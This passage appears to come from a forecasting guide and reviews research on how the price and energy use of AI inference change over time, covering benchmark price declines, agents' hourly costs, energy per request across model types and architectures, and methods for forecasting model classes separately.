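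Roodman and Bye probably give the wrong date in one of their examples. They say that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025 and that matching its 75 percent on GPQA Diamond became 725 times cheaper in just under 18 months. But that was the release date of o3-mini, and the full o3 came out in April. If the example refers to the full o3, the fall took about 15 months, and the price fell by a factor of about 190 per year rather than 80. Either rate is far above the average of 13, so the example isn't typical.

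Their finding that the decline slows as a capability ages is more useful for forecasting. When a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls by 66 percent a quarter, or by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later it falls by 32 percent a quarter, or by a factor of 4.7 a year. If the logarithmic rate changes steadily between those two points and then stays constant, the price falls about 350-fold in two years and 7,700-fold in four. A constant factor of 13 a year gives 169-fold and 28,600-fold, which is too slow at first but produces a price almost four times too low after four years.

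### Why Zhu finds a much slower decline

Zhu also tried to hold quality constant, but measured the whole market rather than its cheapest edge. The study combines 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number per model, θ, and fits

log(price per token) = α + β × θ + a separate effect for each month

The monthly effects show how the price of a model of given capability changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 percent a year, or a factor of only 1.7 (the 95 percent interval for the annual decline is 10 to 59 percent).

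The estimate depends heavily on the period measured. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the decline, because cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data then. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. The estimate also depends on the benchmarks. Zhu found signs that models might have seen questions from six benchmarks during training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them, and under one treatment of measurement error the estimated annual decline dropped from 53 to 30 percent.

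| Series | What stays fixed | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Score; price per token | Three years to 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score; price of the whole test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye | Score; price per question | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Zhu, all models | Capability index; price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
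| Zhu, cheapest model above a threshold | Capability index; price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6 to 2.3 |

The last row shows that the choice between tracking the whole market and tracking only its cheapest models can't explain the entire gap. Two other differences probably contribute. Zhu's thresholds are the median and upper quartile of models in January 2025. Some models had already reached those levels, so the fast early decline in price may have been over. A price per token also misses the savings when a newer model needs fewer tokens. In the FrontierMath example, those savings more than accounted for the fall in cost.

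Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task, but every interval includes zero, so the data don't show whether the price fell. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months, and the sample includes only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices. The result is therefore not evidence against the factor of 13.

A factor of 5 to 10 a year seems a reasonable central range for the fall in the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score, with a faster rate for abilities that have only just appeared. Applying this range to whole jobs would be risky, because developers may tune models to well-known benchmarks and because, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article points out, real work also involves retries, checking and approval. The costs of these steps probably fall more slowly.

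### A seller's price and its cost

None of these series directly measures what it costs to run a model. A seller can charge a premium while it has no close competitor and cut the price when one appears, even if its costs haven't changed. Roodman and Bye suggest this as one reason prices fall fastest at first. A shortage of computing capacity can also keep prices up while costs fall.

Gundlach and colleagues separate price from cost by looking at open-weight models. Because anyone can download and host these, their lowest prices should be close to cost. Their calculation, shown here with invented rates, has three steps:

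- Closed models become 6 times cheaper a year and open ones 4 times cheaper. The ratio, 1.5, is the effect of shrinking margins.
- Hardware becomes 1.3 times cheaper a year for the same work.
- The remainder, 4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1, is algorithmic progress in inference.

With Gundlach and colleagues' real data, the remainder was also a factor of about 3. It includes better training data, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and faster software. The estimate is rather uncertain. An earlier version of the analysis gave a factor of 3 to 4 from regressions but about 12 from grouping models by score.

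The distinction matters for long forecasts because a margin can shrink only until the price reaches cost. In the invented case, extrapolating the sixfold annual decline for three years gives a 216-fold fall. If margins disappear after the first year, the fall is 6 × 4 × 4 = 96-fold.

Prices can also be below cost. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the price decline may be a growing subsidy. Using open-weight prices reduces this error somewhat, though hosts could be selling at a loss too. Zhu's use of list prices could bias the index in the other direction, because if large customers' discounts grew during the period, the prices they paid fell faster than the index.

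### What the best models cost to run

To track the price of the frontier, a forecaster records what it cost to test the best-scoring model at each date, at the setting that produced its score. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10. The best models were larger and generated more reasoning. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

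A cut in token prices doesn't necessarily lower the cost per task. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the price of writing to the cache by 75 percent. Even so, the average cost per task on Artificial Analysis's tests rose from $3.14 to $3.69 because answers and reasoning cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026).

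Higher spending can also make technical progress look faster than it is. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly scores rose over time, then did so again with the cost of running the test held constant. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast at constant cost. The difference was much smaller for SWE-bench Verified and for AIME, a school mathematics competition. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved coding and mathematics without directly raising the cost of inference.

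### Ord on the hourly cost of agents

The cost of a fixed benchmark says little about agents, whose hardest feasible tasks keep getting longer. In December 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, proposed a measure for them:

hourly cost = cost of doing a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

The hourly cost is the cost of a job divided by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. In the invented example at the start of this section, the best model's hourly cost rises from $5 to $10 ($40 for a four-hour job). If the cost per job and the time horizon both tripled each year, the hourly cost would stay the same and agents would remain as competitive with people. If the cost per job grew faster than the time horizon, the best agents would become less competitive even as their time horizons lengthened.

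METR couldn't simply give Ord the costs of its tests, because it runs each agent until performance stops improving and often spends far more than necessary. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the money spent, on logarithmic axes. A constant hourly cost appears on this chart as a straight line with a slope of 1. An agent's "sweet spot" is the point where its hourly cost is lowest, and there its curve just touches one of these lines. Beyond that point, each extra minute of horizon costs more, until the curve is nearly flat. Ord defines saturation as the point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that 10 percent more money buys only 1 percent more horizon.

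Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour on the chart. At their sweet spots, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour, and o3 cost $40 an hour. Hourly costs were much higher near the agents' limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total cost rose from about $10 to $240 for a task 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt. Half of those attempts fail, so each success would cost about $1,050 if failures were random and easy to recognise.

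On the chart, agents with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects rising spending, and practical use will fall further and further behind it.

The chart isn't enough to establish that conclusion, as Ord partly acknowledges. It covers only a few agents, and Ord didn't plot their costs against release dates. OpenAI's models have the highest hourly costs, but METR estimated their prices from those of o1, so they may be several times too high. Grok 4 came out well after Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had the same cost at its sweet spot, so this pair shows no increase over time.

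### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives a further reason to expect expensive inference. Ord argues that matching the improvement from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Once it is a large part, Ord expects most further gains from it to require far more reasoning tokens per answer, a cost that recurs with every use.

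The estimate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. As Epoch AI describes them, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

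This method is fragile because a small change in slope produces a large change in the compute estimate. If the rounded scores are taken literally, reinforcement learning gains 33 points per two powers of ten. A gain of 60 points would then need 3.6 powers of ten, or about 4,300 times more compute rather than 10,000. Ord also compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5 and got broadly consistent results, but the comparisons cover only a handful of models from one company.

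### The replies

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that more inference is often a more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already do, and that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by teaching models to make use of longer outputs. Its first objection is that the cost is temporary. Every model in Ord's cost analysis was among the best when it came out, so the analysis can't show how cheaply later models do the same tasks.

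The cost of a given capability can fall in several ways. Developers can train a small model on the reasoning of a large one (*distillation*), improve the software that serves it, and train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer chips also do more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that together these changes cut the cost by "very roughly" a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the upper rate, a job that first costs $50,000 costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

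Epoch AI also doubts that the rate will last. Models below some minimum size may never be good general agents, and heavily distilled models seem less reliable outside benchmarks.

Its second objection is that outsiders have to read the slopes for reinforcement learning from a few points on a chart, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one called GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1. If a better algorithm doubled the slope, the 10,000 in Ord's calculation would become 100, the same as for inference.

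*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a different objection. It argues that a rising bill is no cause for concern if the jobs are getting bigger too, since people also charge more for an eight-hour job than for a one-hour job. The important measure is the agent's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same job. If a new model can do longer tasks at the same small share, similar gains can continue without making agents uncompetitive, but if it needs a growing share, the gains will become uneconomic once the cost approaches a human wage.

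Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the systems that achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But its charts use made-up data to illustrate the argument, so they don't test it.

This reply conflicts with Ord's measure less than it appears to. Ord divides the cost of a task by the time it takes a human, which already adjusts for the size of the task. At a constant wage, this hourly cost and the AI's cost as a share of human cost always rise and fall together. The disagreement is factual, and a reader of Redwood Research's post suggested checking whether the cost of tasks at the horizon doubles faster than the horizon itself. That would settle it if METR published suitable costs for enough models.

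The results from Gundlach and colleagues partly test the disagreement between Ord and Redwood Research. A GPQA Diamond question takes a person as long in 2025 as in 2024, so when the best models cost more per question, their cost also rises relative to a person's. By Redwood Research's definition, that is progress from inference scaling. The evidence therefore favours Ord on science questions and Redwood Research on the mathematics and programming tests, where progress depended much less on higher spending.

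### When a new ability becomes affordable

Ord's argument does retain an important point for forecasters: an agent may be able to do a task well before it is worth paying the agent to do it. The delay is

years = ln(initial cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ ln(yearly factor by which the cost falls)

One scenario starts from Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3, which may be too high, and assumes that buyers wait until the price falls to the human rate of $120 an hour, or to a tenth of that rate, $12.

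| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Years to $120 an hour | Years to $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 13 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

At the rates measured on benchmarks, the delay is short enough that many forecasts could omit it, but at the slower rate Zhu found for the price per token, it could matter more than most other assumptions.

A constant delay shifts the whole trend later without changing its slope. But if the initial hourly cost rises from one generation of agents to the next, the delay grows and the affordable time horizon lengthens more slowly than METR's. Suppose the initial hourly cost doubles each year and then falls fivefold a year for any given task. Each year of progress at the frontier then adds ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or 0.43 years, to the delay, so the affordable horizon takes 1.43 years to make the progress that the frontier makes in one. If METR's horizon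 doubled every four months, the affordable one would double every 5.7 months.

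## Comparing energy use across model types and architectures

The energy figures so far mostly describe language models that answer in text. Other kinds of AI use far more or far less energy per request. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, lists 0.0023 watt-hours for labelling a short text and 124 watt-hours for generating a short video clip, about 54,000 times as much.

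Researchers know much less about how these figures change over time, because most classes of model have been measured only once or twice. Some studies ran many models on the same chips and metered the electricity. Others calculated energy use from FLOP, which covers a longer period but gives less accurate absolute values.

### Image classifiers and early language models

Image classifiers, which assign a label such as "goldfish" to a photograph, have the longest record. In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) collected the FLOP that published classifiers needed for one image. They estimated energy use rather than measuring it, dividing each model's FLOP by the estimated FLOP per joule of Nvidia chips when the model was released.

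In 2012, AlexNet used 1.42 billion FLOP per image and correctly classified 56 percent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test. The most accurate model of 2021 used 1,040 billion FLOP per image and classified 90 percent correctly. Compute per image therefore grew 732-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Energy grew more slowly because chips improved. If chip efficiency grew 1.26-fold a year, the long-run rate that EPRI uses, the energy per image of the record-setting models grew roughly 1.65-fold a year.

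The trend was different for models in general use. EfficientNet-B1, from 2019, reached 79 percent accuracy with 1.40 billion FLOP, slightly less compute than AlexNet used. Desislavov and colleagues found that a year or two after each record, somebody usually published a model with similar accuracy that needed far less compute, and that industry tended to adopt it. Across all the classifiers in their data, the estimated energy per image hardly changed.

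They found the same split among early language models, using inputs of 128 tokens and GLUE, a set of nine sentence-understanding tasks. Energy grew faster for the largest language models than for the best classifiers, but it may have fallen for ordinary models. This evidence is more limited because few developers had published how many FLOP their language models needed.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, directly measured the energy use that the earlier study had inferred. They ran 1,200 ImageNet classifiers on an A100 and an H100, read the chips' power sensors, and doubled the batch size from one until the memory was full. Energy per image varied about 10,000-fold between models. The first tenfold increase in energy raised accuracy from about 40 to 80 percent, the second added 7 points, the third added 3, and the last added almost nothing.

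The fitted curve implies that a perfect classifier would use 207 megawatt-hours per image, about a sixth of the electricity used to train GPT-3. Nobody would build such a classifier, so the number mainly shows how unreliable a steep curve is outside the range of its data.

The measurements are also less encouraging than the 2021 estimates about models in general use. When Yang and colleagues sorted the classifiers by year, they found that newer high-energy models were more accurate, and newer models with modest accuracy used less energy. There was much less progress in between, towards models that are accurate and use little energy.

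The simplest way of inferring energy from FLOP assumes that a chip runs at peak speed and maximum power. The classifiers actually used about three times as much energy as this method predicted, and in some cases nearly 40 times as much. A constant threefold error would leave a growth rate unchanged, but the error would change if newer designs used chips less fully. FLOP tracked measured energy fairly well (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.66 for the number of parameters), so the 2021 trends are more credible than the 2021 levels.

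### Text, images and video

Comparisons across tasks usually start from a 2024 study by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, the study benchmarked 80 models on ten specific tasks, along with eight general-purpose models, and found that the general-purpose models took significantly more energy to run.

Bahi rescales its measurements to include the rest of the server and the data centre's overhead. With these included, classifying a text takes 0.0023 watt-hours and writing ten tokens takes 0.053 watt-hours, 23 times as much. A classifier produces its answer in one pass through the network, while a text generator needs a pass for every token.

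The same database lists a short chatbot answer at 0.34 watt-hours, about 150 times as much energy as the text classifier uses. This ratio overstates the extra energy a general-purpose model needs to classify text, because a chatbot asked only for a label could reply in a few tokens. The two figures also come from different hardware and years.

The ML.ENERGY project at the University of Michigan has made the broadest recent measurements. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured 40 models on six tasks, using A100 and H100 chips under loads like those of a busy commercial service. They found that assuming maximum power, as many training estimates do, overstated the chips' energy use by up to 4.1 times. This error goes the opposite way from the one in the classifier study because here the running time was known and only the power was overestimated.

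*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 46 models on Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips. The figures below cover only the B200, with each model at its most efficient settings.

| Output | Joules | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply, average | 184 | 0.05 |
| Reasoned answer to a graduate science question, average | 4,625 | 1.3 |
| Video clip, range between models | 26,000 to 1,160,000 | 7 to 322 |

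Generating a video clip used between 140 and 6,300 times as much energy as an average chat reply. Images used roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much energy as video, and their energy use varied 20-fold between models.

The image and video models in these tests use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in repeated steps. Their energy use depends on the number of steps, the resolution and the number of frames, often more than on the size of the model. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps rather than 28. The video model that used the most energy, HunyuanVideo, generated 129 frames at 720p. A trend in watt-hours per clip would therefore reflect changes in the clips people request as well as changes in the models.

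Chung and colleagues found that diffusion models draw close to a chip's maximum power, while language models draw much less. Diffusion services also can't batch as many requests, because each request takes so long.

This may be why newer chips have reduced energy use more for some model classes than others. Chung and colleagues report that, at equal response speeds, moving from the H100 to the B200 cut energy by a median of 35 percent for language models, 15 percent for image generation and 4 percent for video generation. The video result comes from only 14 comparisons, but applying a chip-efficiency trend from language models to video would probably overstate the savings.

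Image and video inputs also increase a language model's energy use. In three sizes of the Qwen 3 model, image inputs raised the energy per token by a factor of 1.1 to 5.2, and video inputs by a factor of 1.3 to 15. For the smallest model, the ordinary processors couldn't prepare the video fast enough, so the expensive AI chip was often idle, and a faster one would have been idle for even more of the time.

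### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the *active* parameters, those the model uses for that token. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so each token takes roughly 6 billion FLOP, compared with 60 billion for a dense model of the same size. All 30 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

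The inactive experts in a mixture-of-experts model take up memory that could otherwise hold users' key-value caches, which limits the batch size. Large batches also reduce the memory traffic saved by reading only some of the experts, because different users' tokens need different experts. Yang and Armour (2026) estimated in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* that servers handling 14 to 131 requests would use 27 to 97 percent of the experts at each step if routing were random. At the top of that range, the chips would have to fetch nearly the whole model at each step.

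The measured energy savings of mixture-of-experts models are smaller than the reduction in arithmetic. Chung and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters used 3.56 times less energy per token than a dense Qwen 3 model with 32 billion, although it did about a tenth of the arithmetic. A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active, used more energy per token than the dense model despite having fewer active parameters, because it needed more chips to hold all its parameters.

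GPU memory alone can greatly affect the energy a model uses per token. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B left so little free memory on one H100 that the server could handle only 64 requests at once. On two H100s it could handle 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token fell by 68 percent. A single B200 has enough memory for 3,072 requests, so adding a second one only increased the energy.

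When a server handles one request at a time, it fetches only the experts that request needs, so the number of active parameters predicts energy use better. Yang and Armour tested this on an eight-H100 server. Energy per token rose with the number of active parameters, from 9.8 joules for a mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion to 33 joules for a dense model with 70 billion.

In the main tests, on full servers, the rank correlation between active parameters and energy was only 0.28 to 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The tests measured the energy used for whole answers, so differences in answer length also weaken the correlation. A forecaster needs the total and active parameter counts, the typical batch size and the length of the answers.

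### Small and large models

Small models generally use less energy per token, but a forecaster usually wants to know which model uses the least energy for a given job. The main study by Yang and Armour addresses this question with 86 open-weight models, which have 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters and were released between July 2024 and August 2026. They measured the chips' energy use while each model took seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills on a fully loaded server.

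In the main comparison, only 21 of 82 setups were efficient, meaning that no other setup on the same hardware scored at least as well using less energy. The rest typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as a setup that scored at least as well. In the worst case, a 30-billion-parameter Granite model with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as a Gemma mixture-of-experts model of similar total size with reasoning off, and scored two points lower.

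Smaller models do not always use less energy. In the 2025 edition of the ML.ENERGY benchmark, Chung and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-3 could use less energy than the 3.8-billion-parameter version in large batches, because the smaller model's cache took three times as much memory. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a preliminary test on a consumer graphics card, found that a model with 0.8 billion parameters used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models because it reasoned before every answer.

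A single ratio such as performance per watt can hide low accuracy. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "goldfish" to every picture. It would get 0.1 percent of ImageNet right using almost no energy, so its ratio would be excellent.

Energy comparisons also depend on how many requests a model serves at once. According to Yang and Armour, the 2025 study *Intelligence per Watt* measured more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip, mostly with one request at a time. In Yang and Armour's own tests, serving requests one at a time multiplied the energy per token by 2.9 to 18.5, with an average of 6.6. Testing this way can therefore change how models compare as well as inflate every figure.

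Changing the hardware affected comparisons less. The same models ranked in almost exactly the same order of energy use on four platforms, from a small desktop machine to a data-centre chip. Ratios between open models measured on one chip should therefore apply reasonably well to others, although the absolute figures don't.

On busy servers, storing parameters as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers cut energy use by about 27 percent with no measurable loss in score. But in batches of 8 to 16 requests, Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit versions used a median of 30 percent more energy, because the extra conversion work used more energy than the smaller numbers saved.

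Energy per point of score showed no detectable trend with release date between 2024 and 2026. The fitted increases on the three main platforms were 7, 18 and 77 percent a year, but none was distinguishable from zero. This seems surprising given the prices in the previous section, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for a fixed score.

This is partly because those prices follow the cheapest model at each date, while the energy trend averages over all models. The lowest energy per point in the study did fall, by a factor of 5 to 32 compared with the oldest models. But the study includes few models from before mid-2025, so both results are tentative.

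When developers replaced a model with a new one of the same size, the median change in energy use was also small. Without reasoning, the newer versions scored 7.6 points higher for about the same energy. Desislavov and colleagues had similarly found that the performance of classifiers in general use rose while their energy per use stayed roughly constant.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Some models let the user turn reasoning on or off. These provide the cleanest test of how much energy reasoning uses, because the model's parameters, the chip and the questions all stay the same.

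Yang and Armour measured 44 such pairs. Switching reasoning on multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. The benefit varied widely between model families. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while the Qwen models lost 0.7.

The limit on answer length explains some of the losses. The tests cut answers off at between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and 17 percent of requests hit the limit with reasoning on, compared with 3 percent with it off. When Yang and Armour raised the limit for four models, scores on a school mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, but energy use rose by a factor of up to 6.1. The 3.7 figure therefore applies to reasoning with limited answer length, and reasoning without a limit would use more energy.

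Long answers use more energy per token as well as more tokens. In those four models, energy use per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high for the last 8,000 or so tokens as for the first 8,000. The growing caches filled the memory, so the server handled fewer requests at once while drawing nearly the same power.

The results of a smaller paired test in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) seem to conflict with this. One model was run on two sets of mathematics problems, and its energy use per token was almost identical with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised total energy by 76 percent on the harder set and 21 percent on the easier one, in line with the increase in tokens.

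But the server's chips used about 17.5 joules per token, within the range that Yang and Armour measured for single requests. It was probably handling very few requests at once, in which case the caches wouldn't have forced it to shrink its batches.

These ratios are much lower than some published ones, mainly because other comparisons change more than the reasoning setting.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Energy with reasoning ÷ without |
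|---|---|---|
| Yang and Armour, 44 pairs | Model and questions | 3.7 |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Model and questions | 1.2 and 1.8 |
| Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B | Model only | 23 |
| *MÖVE* | Questions and approximate size | 1.7 to 14.3 |
| AI Energy Score | Prompts | 30 |

The factor of 23 compares the energy used per answer on graduate science questions with reasoning to that used in casual conversation without it. Chung and colleagues attribute it to answers that are 11 times as long and use 2.1 times as much energy per token. The comparison fairly reflects how people might use the two modes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of turning reasoning on, because the tasks also differ.

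*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared energy use within three pairs of similarly sized models. The ratio between the two models fell from 14.3 in the smallest pair to 1.7 in the largest. Three pairs from different developers are not enough to show that size caused the decline.

Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning models used 30 times more energy on average to answer 1,000 prompts than models that lacked reasoning or had it disabled. The figure comes from the AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), a version of the same story published a day earlier, gave the figure as 100. The later figure is presumably a correction, but it still mixes comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off with comparisons between different models.

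The difficulty of the questions probably matters too. On the harder mathematics problems in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, the model wrote about 6,000 tokens even with reasoning off, so turning reasoning on couldn't multiply the length by much. On an easy question, it could lengthen the output from one sentence to several pages.

Answer length and model size also multiply each other's effect on energy use. Oviedo and colleagues cite an ML.ENERGY measurement of 9.3 watt-hours for answers averaging about 9,000 tokens from a model built on DeepSeek's V3. That is 3.7 joules per token, around 12 times what the Qwen 3 32B model used per token on the science questions.

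### Energy and trends by class

The watt-hours in the table come from Bahi, who adjusts published figures to cover servers and data-centre overhead but not idle machines. For example, he multiplies figures for the AI chips alone by 1.72, a factor he takes from Google's accounts.

Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study of commercial services and range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours. Analysts calculated the figure for coding agents by multiplying token counts by an assumed energy per token. An empty cell means no comparable figure or series exists.

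| Class | Energy per unit of work | Direction and rate | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, most accurate | | FLOP up 2.1 times a year, 2012 to 2021; energy up more slowly | Trend inferred from FLOP |
| Image classifiers, general use | 0.0079 Wh per image | Almost constant, 2012 to 2021 | Level from one set of measurements; trend inferred from FLOP |
| Early language models, largest | | Up, faster than for classifiers | Inferred from FLOP; few models |
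| Early language models, general use | 0.0023 Wh per text classified | Constant or falling | Level from one set of measurements; trend inferred from FLOP |
| Chat models without reasoning | 0.34 Wh per short answer | About constant between versions of the same size, with rising scores | Level mostly modelled; trend measured on common hardware, 2024 to 2026 |
| Reasoning models | 4.7 Wh per answer | Up by a fifth or more a year on two of three platforms; down 6 percent between versions of the same size | Level mostly from one model-based study; short measured trend |
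| Mixtures of experts | 3.6 times less per token than a dense model of similar total size | | Measured on common hardware; one pair of models |
| Image generation | 1.2 Wh per image | | Measured; three estimates |
| Video generation | 124 Wh per short clip | | Measured; few models, with very different clips |
| Coding agents | 150 Wh per delegated task | | Estimated from token counts |

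## Deciding which kinds of model to forecast separately

Separate forecasts help when classes of model grow at different rates or when the mix of classes changes. A difference in level isn't enough reason to separate them. Generating a short video clip takes tens of thousands of times as much energy as labelling a short text, but if both totals grew at the same rate, a single series for their sum would give the same forecast. Separate forecasts also have a drawback, because each class has fewer data points and its growth rate is therefore less certain.

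### A procedure for choosing classes

1. Name the quantity, its unit and the date. "Average watt-hours per chatbot answer in 2028" is specific enough to forecast, while "AI energy use" isn't.
2. List candidate classes, using features that people know when a model comes out, such as what it produces or whether it reasons before answering.
3. Test whether the classes differ in level, in slope (their growth rate) or in both. The best test is which version better predicts data that the forecaster kept out of the fit.
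4. Check that each class has enough data, counting both the models and the years they span. When Epoch AI looked for breaks in the growth of training compute in 2024, it required at least ten models on each side of a break.
5. Ask whether the boundary will last until the forecast date. Developers may merge two classes into one product, or stop making one of them.

### How a changing mix moves the average

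Suppose that a chat answer takes 0.3 watt-hours and a reasoning answer 3.9, which are close to the published estimates for short and long answers. The average is

average = share of chat answers × 0.3 + share of reasoning answers × 3.9

| Share of reasoning answers | Calculation | Average | Reasoning's share of the electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 3.9 | 0.48 Wh | 41 percent |
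| 50 percent | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 3.9 | 2.1 Wh | 93 percent |

The average rises 4.4-fold although neither kind of answer uses more energy than before. A forecaster who saw only the average might conclude that models were becoming less efficient and project another 4.4-fold rise, to 9.2 watt-hours. Further change in the mix could raise the average to at most 3.9 watt-hours, which it would reach if every answer used reasoning.

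The changing mix can also hide an efficiency improvement. If the energy needed for each kind of answer halved while the share of reasoning answers rose from 5 to 50 percent, the average energy per answer would still more than double, from 0.48 to 1.05 watt-hours.

Splitting the series avoids these mistakes, but the forecaster must also forecast the share. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so an exponential trend will eventually give an impossible answer.

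### Pooled, separate and partially pooled regression

Growth trends are easiest to fit on a logarithmic scale. Let y be the logarithm (base 10) of the quantity, t the time in years and k the class. A forecaster can then choose between three models:

- **Pooled:** y = a + b × t. All classes share one level, a, and one slope, b.
- **Separate:** y = aₖ + bₖ × t. Each class has its own level and slope, and the data for one class have no effect on the others.
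- **Partially pooled:** y = aₖ + bₖ × t, with the added assumption that the slopes bₖ scatter around a common slope b with a standard deviation of τ.

Forecasters can also compromise by giving each class its own level but fitting one slope to all of them. This suits classes that differ in size but grow at similar rates.

To test whether two slopes differ, the forecaster divides the gap between them by its uncertainty:

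z = (b₁ − b₂) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the slopes. A result beyond about 2 in either direction suggests a real difference. A smaller one may only mean that there are too few data to tell.

Partial pooling avoids an all-or-nothing choice. It moves each class's slope towards the common one, and moves it further when the class has little data:

estimate = w × the class's own slope + (1 − w) × the common slope, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

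OpenAI's flagship GPT models are a good test case. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the training compute of five of them and found growth of 10.9 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4.0 to 62.6. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, that is a slope of 1.04 with a standard error of about 0.36. Training compute for the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together grew about 5 times a year, a slope of 0.70. The slopes for the three individual companies differed by roughly 0.1, which can serve as τ.

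The weight w is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.13), or 0.07, and the estimate is 0.07 × 1.04 + 0.93 × 0.70 = 0.72, or 5.3 times a year. If the standard error had been 0.05 instead of 0.36, the GPT series' weight would have been 0.80 and the estimate 9.4 times a year. Epoch AI also got 5.3 when it used a larger sample of OpenAI's top models. Some agreement was to be expected, because those models helped to set the common slope, but 5.3 is still a more sensible forecast than 10.9.

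### The "three eras" of training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to split a compute trend, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected 123 milestone models published between 1952 and 2022, and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also proposed that a separate trend of large-scale models began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. These models used about 100 times more compute than others of their time, but their compute grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

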